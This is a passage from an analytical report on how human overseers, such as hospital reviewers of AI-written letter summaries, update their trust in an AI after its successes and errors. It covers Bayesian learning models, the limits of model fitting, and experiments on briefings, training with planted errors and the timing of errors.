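An overseer who already puts the AI's accuracy at 98% can raise her estimate by at most 2 points. Suppose her learning rate is 0.10 for successes and 0.02 for failures. A success moves her belief to 98.2%, which she rounds to 98% when she reports it. A failure moves it to about 96%. Someone reading her reports would conclude that she reacts to failures and ignores successes, even though she gives successes five times the weight of failures.

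Small slips also matter more near the top of the scale. If a reviewer accidentally moves the slider from 98 to 99 after a success, she has closed half of the remaining gap, which looks like a learning rate of 0.50. In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that the higher people's belief already was, the less likely they were to change a report. A supervisor can reduce the problem by testing reviewers on documents that are difficult for the AI, so that a sensible estimate is nearer the middle of the scale. The supervisor could also ask them how many errors they expect in the next 1,000 summaries, which leaves more room for small changes.

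Large drops in trust after failures are weak evidence that a person overweights failures. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that failures lowered trust more than successes raised it, even when 12 of 40 trials were failures, so the difference does not depend on failures being very rare. But a fair learner who believed an aid was right 70% of the time would also react more than twice as strongly to a failure as to a success.

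### When unequal weights are sensible

If an overseer learns only whether an output was right or wrong, and that information is reliable, Bayes' rule gives both outcomes the same learning rate. Different rates may be correct when the information is unreliable or when she also learns something else from it.

Suppose she believes the AI is right 90% of the time, and family doctors complain about 80% of wrong summaries but also about 5% of right ones. When a complaint arrives, the probability that the summary was wrong is 64%. The complaint should therefore lower her estimate only 60% as far as a confirmed error would. An analyst who entered every complaint as a failure would wrongly conclude that she discounts failures, when she is only allowing for mistaken complaints.

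In Li and Steyvers's experiment on stated confidence, people's general trust in the overconfident AI changed faster after errors, but the weight they gave to its stated confidence changed faster after successes (a rate of 0.55, against 0.05 after errors). Both differences reversed with the underconfident AI. One person can therefore learn more from failures about one aspect of an AI and more from successes about another. A model with only one rate for successes and one for failures would mix these two patterns.

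In some tasks, ignoring one kind of outcome is even the best strategy. *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* studied how people work out the order of a set of items from comparisons between pairs. In simulations with limited feedback, learners did best when they learned only about the winner of each comparison, or only about the loser. Of 128 participants who received such feedback, 64 learned almost entirely about winners and 15 almost entirely about losers. Learning about an AI's accuracy is a different task, but the result is a reason to work out what a fair learner would do in the task being studied before calling an asymmetry a bias.

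### Testing the method on simulated overseers

Parameter recovery tests whether a method can measure what it is meant to. A supervisor, or more likely an analyst working for her, would do it as follows.

1. Choose settings for an imaginary overseer, such as a starting belief of 0.75, a success rate of 0.10 and a failure rate of 0.02.
2. Simulate her estimates for the same outcomes that the real overseer saw, including some rounding and carelessness.
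3. Fit the model to the simulated estimates as if the settings were unknown.
4. Repeat this many times, with other settings too, and compare the fitted values with the true ones.

If fitting can return anything from 0 to 0.10 when the true failure rate is 0.02, a fitted rate of 0.02 in a real record means little. Very low rates, the ones that matter for someone like Tom, can be especially hard to measure. In *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence*, the fitted learning rates for negative outcomes were so small that the researchers could not recover them, and they added a model with that rate set to zero.

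Model recovery applies the same idea to the choice between models. The analyst simulates records from each model, fits all the candidates to every record, and counts how often the comparison selects the model that generated the record. Biswas and colleagues did this with 25 simulated records per model, each with ten outcomes, like the real records in their experiment.

| How the simulated person reported beliefs | Correctly identified |
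|---|---|
| Never changed the estimate | 60% |
| Changed it only when the evidence called for a large enough move | 48% |
| Had separate learning rates for successes and failures | 40% |
| Underweighted evidence and stayed close to the last report | 16% |
| Underweighted all evidence equally | 8% |
| Underweighted evidence and gradually forgot it | 4% |
| Underweighted evidence and rounded the answers | 4% |

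Even when a simulated person treated successes and failures differently, the method usually chose another model. With only 25 records, the true rate at which it chooses the right model could be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. For a simulated person who underweights all evidence equally, the method did little better than picking a model at random.

The percentages do not measure how often a label is right. In the real data, 26% of records received the label for separate learning rates. If 30% of people really learned that way, the method would correctly label 40% of them, or 12% of all records. More than half of the records with that label would then come from people who learned in some other way.

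Biswas and colleagues therefore treat the labels as descriptions of records, not as diagnoses of people. Their data do support some conclusions about the group, such as how often reports stayed the same and whether any single model described everyone well (none did). Ten outcomes for one reviewer can at most give a supervisor a reason to collect more outcomes.

Studying more people reduces random errors, which cancel out, but errors caused by a wrong starting belief or an ignored habit tend to go in one direction. A hospital could therefore measure a thousand reviewers and get a precise but wrong answer. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated a population whose members, on average, avoided repeating their choices. The fitted model still showed a false bias toward good outcomes, because the members who repeated their choices distorted the average more than those who avoided repeating them.

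### An experiment that separates the two faults

A better approach is to control both the prior and the evidence. Suppose the AI summarises 95% of short letters correctly but only 70% of long ones, and reviewers are about to check 100 summaries of long letters. A random half of the reviewers hear only the figure for short letters, so their briefing is optimistic but contains nothing false. The other half hear the figure for long letters.

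All reviewers then see 14 correct and 6 wrong summaries among the first 20, but in different orders. For a random half of each briefing group, the first 12 alternate between wrong and correct, and the next 8 are all correct. The other half see the same sequence in reverse, so most of their wrong summaries come late. Spreading out the wrong summaries makes reviewers less likely to think the system has broken down. The last 80 summaries are 70% correct and come in the same mixed order for everyone.

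Reviewers state their belief before the first summary and after each result. They have to check every summary, so they can't miss failures by skipping checks. They also learn whether each summary was right and what caused any error, so they can't blame failures on bad scans.

The table shows what four kinds of learner would believe after 20 summaries and after 100. All four accept the briefing they hear and hold it with a strength of 10.

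| Kind of learner | Optimistic briefing, failures early | Optimistic briefing, successes early | Accurate briefing, failures early | Accurate briefing, successes early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates fairly | 0.78, then 0.72 | 0.78, then 0.72 | 0.70, then 0.70 | 0.70, then 0.70 |
| Always gives failures a fifth of their weight | 0.93, then 0.92 | 0.93, then 0.92 | 0.83, then 0.90 | 0.83, then 0.90 |
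| Does so only while believing the AI is over 80% accurate | 0.93, then 0.92 | 0.93, then 0.92 | 0.70, then 0.70 | 0.83, then 0.90 |
| Has a constant learning rate of 0.10 | 0.85, then about 0.70 | 0.62, then about 0.70 | 0.82, then about 0.70 | 0.59, then about 0.70 |

If prior optimism is the only fault, reviewers given the optimistic briefing start with estimates that are too high and then lower them, while those given the accurate briefing finish where they started. In that case, the order of the first 20 summaries makes no difference once reviewers have seen them all.

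If reviewers always discount failures, the order still makes no difference, but even those given the accurate briefing become too trusting. Their estimate rises from 0.70 to 0.90 while the AI keeps getting 70% of summaries right. An optimistic prior cannot explain this, because these reviewers started with an accurate estimate.

If reviewers discount failures only once they trust the AI, three of the four groups end up with a belief of about 0.90. Only the group that hears the accurate figure and sees failures early keeps an accurate belief. The optimistic briefing does lasting harm in this case because it keeps trust high enough that reviewers continue to discount failures.

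A constant learning rate has the opposite effect after 20 summaries, when reviewers who saw failures early have the higher estimate. The difference disappears by the end.

The experiment has to run long enough for a fair learner's prior to lose most of its influence. With a prior strength of 10, the gap between the two briefings shrinks from 25 points to about 2 after 100 summaries. With a strength of 50, the gap would still be about 8 points after 100 summaries, and reviewers would need about 450 to bring it down to 2.5. *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward* gives some evidence that optimism fades in this way. Optimistic people overestimated the chance of a reward when they were uncertain about it, but this effect disappeared as uncertainty fell.

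The researchers also need to check that the briefing worked. If reviewers are as skeptical of the 95% figure as Hutchinson and colleagues' students seemed to be of the 90% they heard, the two groups will start closer together than planned, and the experiment will need more people to detect how the gap changes.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should write down what each hypothesis predicts and what result would count against it, because with 18 models to choose from, someone could explain almost any pattern afterward. For example, if reviewers with the accurate briefing finished close to 0.70 in both orders, that would count against both kinds of discount. Simulating the experiment beforehand would show how many reviewers it needs and whether the planned analysis can tell the four kinds of learner apart.

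Each reviewer gets only one briefing and one order, so the experiment gives better evidence about reviewers in general than about any individual. To learn about individuals, the hospital could repeat it with several kinds of document, changing the briefing and the order each time. It would also have to randomize the order of the document types, because Biswas and colleagues found that experience with an AI on one task slightly affects what people expect of it on the next.

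## Choosing and briefing overseers to correct the starting belief

If reviewers start out too optimistic but learn normally, a hospital can hire people who expect less of the AI or brief its current reviewers differently. Little evidence supports using a questionnaire to choose whom to hire. Briefing is more promising, but it changes a reviewer's belief only as far as she trusts what she is told.

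### The expectation that machines do not err

One source of optimism is the perfect automation schema, the general assumption that machines, unlike people, do not make mistakes. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), people who start with this assumption trust a machine too much at first and then quickly lose that trust after any error. The schema could therefore lead people to use automation too much or too little, the two problems that motivated the three studies in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003).

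*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire to measure this schema. One part measures high expectations, and the other measures all-or-none thinking, which is how unforgiving a person is when a machine fails.

High expectations correspond to the mean of the prior. A weak prior can look like all-or-none thinking, even when the updating is fair. Suppose two reviewers both expect the AI to be right 99% of the time, one with a prior strength of 10 and the other with a strength of 100. After one error, fair updating lowers the first reviewer's estimate to 90% and the second's only to 98%. The first reviewer seems unforgiving, but she has followed Bayes' rule. She is also the safer of the two, as long as she finds that first error.

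It is unclear how many people hold the schema. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues write in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent research contradicts the earlier evidence for it. A reviewer can also be far too optimistic without expecting perfection, as Maria was when she expected 95%.

### Predicting trust from personality

In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) tested whether a survey could predict how a person's trust would develop. They measured 28 characteristics of 130 people, who then completed 100 short trials of a simulated surveillance task. Participants steered a drifting circle with a joystick while an automated detector indicated whether a set of drone photos showed a threat. They could rely on the detector or switch screens to check the photos themselves. The detector was right 62% to 70% of the time, depending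 on the group. After each trial, participants learned whether it had been right and rated their trust in it.

The researchers sorted participants into three types. The 91 "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that changed smoothly, the 25 "disbelievers" had low trust throughout, and the trust of the 14 "oscillators" swung widely. The types differed in seven characteristics:

- masculinity, here meaning belief in different roles for men and women
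- positive mood
- extraversion
- neuroticism
- intellect, meaning wide interests and imagination
- how useful they expected autonomous systems to be
- the high-expectations part of the perfect automation schema

A decision tree, which sorts people through a series of questions about their scores, used these seven to predict each person's type with 70% accuracy.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because calling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would also have been right for 91 of the 130 people, or 70%. The tree was better at finding the rarer types, identifying 88% of disbelievers and all of the oscillators. But if those rates applied to the whole sample, it must have mislabeled about 36 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers, who would then make up about half of the people it labeled disbelievers or oscillators. Chung and Yang also chose the seven characteristics using data from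 everyone, including the people they later tested the tree on, so it would probably do worse with new people.

A bigger problem for the hospital is that these types would not identify Maria or Tom. "Bayesian" here means only that a person's trust ratings closely followed a Beta model with separate gains for successes and failures, whatever those gains were. Tom's steadily rising trust would fit such a model very well, so he would be classed with the Bayesians, the largest group. The tree is better suited to finding people who trust too little. On average, disbelievers' fitted settings imply a starting trust of about 0.18 and a weight for failures about 15 times the weight for successes, so they seem to have started too pessimistic and then overweighted failures.

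The questionnaire scores also provide little evidence about the schema. On the five-point scale for high expectations, the three types averaged between 1.55 and 2.14, so not many participants can have expected near-perfect automation. All-or-none thinking did not differ detectably between the types, even though they reacted to errors very differently. Propensity to trust differed only marginally.

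### From attitudes to reliance

Even a questionnaire that predicts trust may not predict what people sign. *Adjust for Trust* reports that personality, and propensity to trust in particular, does not predict reliance on AI, but the two works it cites provide less evidence than this suggests. One is a review of research on trust in AI, which is an attitude, not a measure of reliance. The other, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), measured reliance but did not ask about propensity to trust.

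In its second experiment, 316 people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens, most of them with help from an AI that recommended the best medicine 60% of the time. The researchers measured how often each person gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best. Neither the Big Five personality traits nor need for cognition (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking) significantly predicted how often people did this.

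Personality may still influence attitudes somewhat. In *Trusting the Machine*, the Big Five explained a moderate share of the differences in propensity to trust AI, and more conscientious and more neurotic people scored lower. But a hospital that selects overseers for personality depends on three links, from personality to propensity, from propensity to the prior, and from the prior to reliance. If each link had a correlation of 0.5, and personality affected reliance in no other way, personality and reliance would have a correlation of only 0.125, and personality would explain less than 2% of the differences in reliance.

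The hospital should not assume that hiring people who know more about AI will lower optimism either. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people with higher AI literacy started with higher expectations, as did people with a greater propensity to trust. People who understand AI may still be better at other parts of the job.

### Trying people out

In the alien experiment, past behavior predicted who would follow bad recommendations better than personality did. People who followed them more than most in the first half of the session tended to do the same in the second. The published statistics imply that roughly two in three people stayed on the same side of that divide. Participants received no feedback during the main task, so they had little reason to change. Reviewers who hear about errors may be less consistent.

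A hospital could therefore give applicants a trial shift with planted errors, which should be as busy as the real job. When participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering, they went along with bad recommendations 41% of the time without a timer and 59% of the time with one. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, people's behavior in an unhurried first shift did not predict their behavior later, after they had worked against the clock, though that comparison included only 41 people.

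The hospital should also record each applicant's own reading before showing the AI's. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, agreeing with an AI is not evidence of relying on it if the person would have given the same answer anyway.

A trial shift shows how much someone relies on the AI, but not why. To find out why, the hospital can ask applicants how often they expect this particular AI to be right. Such beliefs seem to be correlated with reliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, 60 laypeople answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients, all with an AI's advice, and rated their trust in it after every case. The higher their latest rating, the more often they switched to the AI's answer when it contradicted their own. Because participants also learned about the AI during the session, the ratings did not measure prior belief alone.

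The hospital can still hire an applicant who expects 95% accuracy from an AI that gets 70% of its summaries right. She has had no chance to learn the AI's actual accuracy, and telling her is easier than finding someone else.

### Domain expertise

Experience in the field has two separate effects. It may lower the prior, since *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* cites medical studies in which less experienced practitioners trusted AI more than experienced ones did. It also helps people recognize errors, as it did for the advanced programmers in the coding study. An experienced pharmacist might catch more wrong doses than a new graduate even if both had the same opinion of the AI.

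This is a good reason to hire the pharmacist, but her low rate of missed errors does not show that her prior is accurate. She may expect too much of the AI and still notice an obviously lethal dose. If the hospital moves her to summaries outside her specialty, her optimism will matter more, because fewer errors will be obvious to her.

Experts can also underrate an AI, or seem to. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites one study in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. It cites another in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice. A senior doctor who is scornful of the system in an interview may therefore accept its output as readily as anyone else.

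### What descriptions do to expectations

Two sets of experiments from 2022 and 2023 tested how descriptions of a nonexistent AI affect people's expectations. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people solve word puzzles and told some of them that an adaptive system would adjust the difficulty to help them perform well, but the puzzles did not change.

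In the first experiment, with 255 people in the final analysis, the system was described either as responding to errors or as reading stress from a webcam. Only the error-response description raised expectations significantly above those of a group that expected no help. In the second experiment, 75 people worked both with the supposed webcam system and without it. They expected to solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it, but they solved 61.2% and 60.8%, a difference of less than one puzzle. Afterward, they still rated their performance as better with the system.

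The participants had worked on 80 puzzles without discovering that the AI did nothing. They could see how well they were doing, but not which successes were due to the AI. A reviewer who judges an AI by how smoothly her shift went is in much the same position, so she could keep believing an inflated description of it even after a lot of experience. The comparison is imperfect because participants were predicting their own performance rather than the accuracy of an AI's output.

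Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to lower expectations instead. They told about half of 64 participants that an AI system was unreliable and had worsened performance and increased stress in earlier users. They told the others that it was reliable and improved performance. Both groups then identified briefly shown letters, believing that the AI, which did not exist, was on for half of the task. Participants expected to do better with the AI on, and the negative description did not detectably change that expectation.

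The researchers then repeated the negative description online with 90 people, and required about half of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Those without this requirement expected to get about 20 more answers right out of 200 with the AI than without it. The group that had to answer correctly expected about 3 more, which could have been chance. This group still expected to be faster and to do better overall with the AI, although they had just read that it would make them worse.

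A warning can evidently fail because people skim it, and making sure they understand it helps. The descriptions were general, whereas a briefing for an overseer can give a specific error rate, but people seem to discount such figures too. Hutchinson and colleagues' students seemed skeptical of the 90% they heard, and in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, the experiment on judging ages, a stated accuracy made almost no difference to people's final estimates.

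*Adjust for Trust* tested a more specific warning in 2026, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. When participants saw these reasons only while their reported trust was above 8 out of 10, they accepted 10% to 23% fewer wrong answers at those times. Showing the reasons with every answer helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, highly trusting people did worse than with no warnings. The researchers suspect that people stop reading such warnings closely if they always appear. If so, a notice on every summary that "AI can make mistakes" is unlikely to help Maria much.

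### How far a stated error rate moves a belief

The Beta-Bernoulli formula shows how much depends on whether a reviewer believes the figure. Suppose the AI gets 70% of long letters right. Maria expects 95%, with a prior strength of 20, until her manager corrects himself and tells her the true figure. If she gives his statement the weight of k observations, her new belief is

belief = (nm + ks) / (n + k)

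where m and n are the mean and strength of her prior, and s is the accuracy he states. The table also includes a reviewer with a firmer prior.

| Prior strength | Before the briefing | If it counts as 5 observations | If it counts as 50 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

A briefing that counts as 5 observations has the same effect as checking 5 summaries at the AI's true error rate. If Maria opens the original letter only when she believes the AI is less than 80% accurate, she has to give the briefing the weight of more than 30 observations before it changes what she does. The reviewer with the firmer prior would need more than 300.

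A supervisor can work out how much weight a briefing received by asking for an estimate before and after it. If b is the belief afterward, then

k = n(m − b) / (b − s)

If Maria's estimate falls from 95% to 90%, k is 20 × 0.05 / 0.20, or 5. The result depends on how well the supervisor measured n, but such a small drop is a clear sign that she did not find the figure convincing.

The hospital can give her good reason to count it for more. A remark that the system is "about 70% accurate" may be a guess, and she would be right to treat it as one. If her manager explains that two pharmacists checked the summaries of 200 recent long letters against the originals and found 60 summaries wrong, she has reason to count the audit as nearly 200 observations, which would take her belief to about 72%. She should count it for less if the audit used an older version of the AI or letters from another ward.

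A convincing briefing also makes her belief harder to change later. Suppose a new version of the AI gets only half of the long letters right, and nobody tells her about the change. If she counted the briefing as 50 observations, she would need about 120 further results before her estimate fell to 60%. If she counted it as 5, she would need about 75, even though her estimate would start higher. The hospital therefore needs to repeat the audit and the briefing whenever the AI changes.

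Sample errors can make a briefing more vivid, but they can also mislead. If the manager shows Maria ten wrong summaries and she treats them as a representative sample, her estimate of the AI's accuracy drops from 95% to 63%, below the true 70%. If he also shows her 23 correct summaries, so that the mix matches the AI's real record, her estimate drops only to 79%.

### The cost of too much suspicion

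A briefing can overcorrect a reviewer's starting belief. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice, the opposite error to accepting incorrect advice. The doctors in *Adjust for Trust* made both errors. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Lowering everyone's trust would have prevented some errors and caused others.

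Suspicion also hurt the overall performance of the disbelievers in Chung and Yang's experiment. They looked at the photos themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers, and did worse on the joystick task. Their total score was 963 out of 1,500, against 1,082. Their score for spotting threats was not detectably better, but it rewarded speed as well as accuracy, so they may have been more accurate but slower. The detector was wrong about a third of the time, and with a better one, the extra checking would have caught even fewer errors.

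Too much suspicion can even make reviewers miss more errors when time is short. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 summaries right, and an automatic check flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, for a total of 170. A reviewer takes 4 minutes to check a summary against the original letter and catches 80% of errors this way. If she checks only the flagged summaries, she finds 64 errors in about 11 hours. Checking the other 830 would take another 55 hours and find 16 more, at about three and a half hours per error.

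That may still be worthwhile if the errors are wrong doses. But if she has only 11 hours and distrusts every summary equally, she will ignore the flags when choosing letters and find about 14 errors instead of 64. A briefing that tells her to "be careful with the AI" doesn't help her decide which letters to check.

### Setting the figure

The figure in the briefing should come from the AI's measured accuracy on the work the reviewer will actually do. Suppose 80% of the hospital's letters are short, and the AI gets 95% of those right but only 70% of the long ones. Its overall accuracy is then 90%. A reviewer who hears this figure and receives only long letters starts out 20 points too optimistic. The briefing should also give separate figures for wrong doses and spelling mistakes, because a combined figure is a poor guide to how often the AI makes either kind of error.

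The people who check the sample should read the original letters before they see the AI's summaries, so that they don't repeat its mistakes. They also need a large enough sample. If 70 of 100 summaries are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 60% to 78%. With 280 right out of 400, the range narrows to about 65% to 74%. The manager should give the range with the figure, because a reviewer who hears only "70%" may think the AI has changed when she finds four errors in her first ten letters.

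After the briefing, the hospital can borrow the comprehension test from Kloft and colleagues and ask Maria how likely the next long summary is to be right. If she says 90%, she has not understood the figure or does not believe it, and her manager can ask which. If she says 40%, the briefing has made her too pessimistic, and he should show her more of the AI's correct work. If she says 70% but keeps signing summaries that contain odd doses without checking them, her starting belief is no longer the problem, so another briefing will not help.

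## Training overseers to learn from AI errors

An overseer learns from an AI's error only if she notices it, gives it proper weight, remembers it and acts on it. Tom noticed the AI's five errors but gave them no weight, so practice at spotting wrong doses would help him little, though it might help a colleague who never notices the errors. A hospital should find out which step fails before it pays for training.

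| Remedy | Step it should repair | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with real failures | Noticing | Checking for other kinds of error |
| Planted errors with immediate feedback | Noticing | Beliefs about how often the AI is wrong |
| An independent ruling on the cause of each error | Weighing | Errors that nobody finds |
| A running tally of the AI's record | Remembering | Reluctance to believe the tally |
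| Giving one's own answer before seeing the AI's | Noticing and acting | Readiness to give up a correct answer |
| A pause or counterargument when trust is high | Acting | The belief itself |

### Practice with real failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and then diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of them, it did fail during training, raising no alarm for two of ten faults. After each practice unit, an experimenter told the students how well they had detected the faults.

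In the test that followed, the aid worked properly for nine faults and then raised no alarm for the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to spot this fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault soon afterward, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second failed to spot it in time. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one failure during the test as the second had learned from training.

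Warnings can help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that it helped to tell people how often an AI was wrong instead of how often it was right. In the spacecraft experiment, though, a general warning had much less effect than two real failures.

Practice seems mainly to have improved how closely students watched for errors. Before a fault occurred, students who had experienced failures looked up 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. But they also had better reason to look. An unbiased learner who expected the alarm to work 95% of the time, and gave that expectation the weight of 20 observations, would lower the figure to 90% after 8 successes in 10 and raise it to 97% after 10 in 10. Practice may therefore have just given people with optimistic priors the evidence they lacked. Bahner and colleagues did not ask the students how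 reliable they thought the aid was, so the experiment can't show whether practice also cures biased updating.

For the last fault, the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of those who accepted it had not checked every reading they needed, but about a fifth had. These students had found the evidence but needed help weighing or understanding it.

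### Planted errors and rulings on their cause

Real failures are rare, and overseers may never hear about them. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult AI about things they don't already know, and that it can take a long time to find out whether financial or career advice was right. A supervisor who plants errors in practice summaries knows the right answer and can tell overseers immediately.

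A reviewer can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones she misses. Suppose she has found 6 real errors in 100 summaries but catches only 10 of 20 planted ones. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, the AI probably made about 12 errors in those 100 summaries. The estimate is rough, because catching 10 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 30% to 70%, but it corrects an undercount she could not have found from her own record.

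But the overseer should not treat the planted errors as evidence about the AI's accuracy, because the supervisor made them. If the AI gets 5% of summaries wrong and the supervisor spoils another 5%, the overseer will see twice as many errors as the AI makes. The supervisor should tell her afterward which errors were planted and keep them out of the AI's record.

The hospital has to correct how someone like Tom weighs evidence about the AI. It could have a colleague establish the cause of each real error before Tom offers an explanation. If Tom blames a bad scan, the colleague would also check the scans behind 20 correct summaries. If many of those are just as bad, scan quality is a poor explanation for the error. Tom would then give a new estimate of the AI's accuracy, and his supervisor would show him how much a fair learner would have changed the estimate. The case for this remedy is based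 on the diagnosis of biased updating, not on a training trial.

### A running tally

A tally of correct and wrong summaries is most useful to a reviewer who remembers recent results better than older ones, because 14 correct summaries and 6 wrong ones come to 70% correct in any order. Someone other than the reviewer should keep the tally, because reviewers who enter their own results might leave out errors they had excused.

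Even a clear summary of an AI's record may change behavior only moderately. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed, and then a summary of the results. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

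Someone who cared only about average earnings would bid 50 cents times the chance of success. On that assumption, the bids imply that people expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42% after seeing rates of 90%, 70% and 50%. A 40-point difference in the record moved the implied belief by only 12 points. A fair learner with a prior strength of about 23 would have moved just as far, so the small shift doesn't by itself show conservative updating. Participants also had to write the tool's instructions for the new diagrams, so some may have doubted their own skill more than the tool's. Since everyone saw the summary, the experiment can't show whether people would have responded less without it.

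Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. The average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Trainers therefore can't count on an AI's most embarrassing mistakes to make a stronger impression than subtle ones, except perhaps on people who know little about AI. Among people who saw five failures on easy diagrams, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid 9 cents less than those who did so at least weekly.

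### The same ten failures for two overseers

Training has to address the reason an overseer overestimates an AI, because different faults can produce the same estimate. Overseer A started with too high an estimate, while overseer B gives each failure a fifth of the weight it should get. After 20 summaries from an AI that is right 70% of the time, both put its accuracy at about 82%, just above the 80% at which they stop checking.

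Suppose their supervisor now shows each of them ten more of the AI's failures, and both treat these like any other results. Afterward they go back to ordinary work and keep hearing how each summary turned out.

| Stage | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| After the first 20 summaries | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| After ten extra failures | 0.660 | 0.780 |
| After 10 more ordinary summaries | 0.667 | 0.804 |
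| After 100 more ordinary summaries | 0.687 | 0.875 |

The failures lower A's estimate by more than 16 points and B's by only 4. B's drop is just enough to make him start checking again, but he stops after about nine more summaries, while A keeps checking. She ends up slightly too pessimistic because ten failures in a row are not a fair sample of the AI's work.

Changing how B counts failures would do more. If he gave every new failure its full weight, he would need no extra failures, and his estimate would fall to 0.73 after 100 ordinary summaries. If he also accepted a tally of the first 20, his estimate would fall to 0.725 at once. Partial success may not be enough. If training raised the weight he gives failures from 0.2 to 0.5, his estimate would still settle at about 0.82. Training would have to raise the weight above 0.58 to keep him checking in the long run.

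### When the errors come

A trainer must also decide when to show the failures. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) asked 111 people to review 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each with a name they believed came from an image classifier. Nineteen of the names were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the correct names first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. About half had studied entomology for at least a year, and the others knew little or nothing about it. Participants rated their trust after every five pictures, and nobody told them which names were wrong.

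The novices trusted the classifier throughout and greatly overestimated its accuracy, and the order in which they saw its outputs made no detectable difference. They couldn't recognize most of its errors, so they learned nothing from the stretch where it performed worst. Training for novices would have to start with how to recognize errors.

The experts reacted strongly to the order in which they saw the classifier's correct names and its errors. Those who saw the correct names first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared, and 21 of the 28 described this change afterward. Those who saw the errors first had low trust that barely recovered. Of these 27, 11 said they had distrusted the classifier all along, and only 8 said their trust had risen. One wrote that its accuracy "got much better towards the end, but by then I distrusted" it. The order also affected the experts' final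 estimates of the classifier's accuracy, although a fair learner who assumed constant accuracy would have reached the same estimate either way.

A more recent experiment points in the other direction. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people worked through 14 images with a simulated classifier, in the role of either a military operator or a social media moderator. The classifier made either no mistakes or one false alarm, which was severe or mild and came first, last or at a random point. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 at the end.

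Average trust was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last. It was lowest, at 2.72, after a severe mistake at the end, compared with 3.35 after a mild one at the end. Clear differences appeared only among people in the military role. When Freel and colleagues left out people who had seen no mistake, timing and severity still mattered, but there was weaker evidence that a late mistake reduced trust more when it was severe.

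The two results conflict less than they seem to. Freel and colleagues asked about trust just after the last image, when a late mistake was fresh. For someone with a constant learning rate of 0.10, a mistake on the first of 14 images would have only a quarter of its original effect by then. Nourani's experts saw about 20 wrong names in a row, which may have convinced them that the classifier was useless before it got anything right. The severity result need not involve learning. A person can trust a classifier less after a dangerous mistake because she now realizes how much harm its errors could do, even if her estimate of its error rate hasn't changed.

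Starting with a flawless demonstration may also be risky. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. No group started with a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, so we can't tell how much the perfect start contributed to these drops.

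### What an early error changes

An early error can lower trust in two ways. Suppose Maria's manager tells her that an AI's summaries are 95% accurate, and she adopts that figure with a prior strength of 20. The first summary she checks is wrong, and her estimate drops to 76%, although fair updating would lower it only to about 90%. She may have replaced her manager's figure with a new prior of 76%, from which she will learn normally. Or she may have kept his figure but counted the error as five failures, and may do the same with every later error.

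The difference matters for training because the effect of a new prior fades as ordinary results come in. But an overseer who habitually counts each failure five times would eventually believe that an AI with 95% accuracy is right only 79% of the time.

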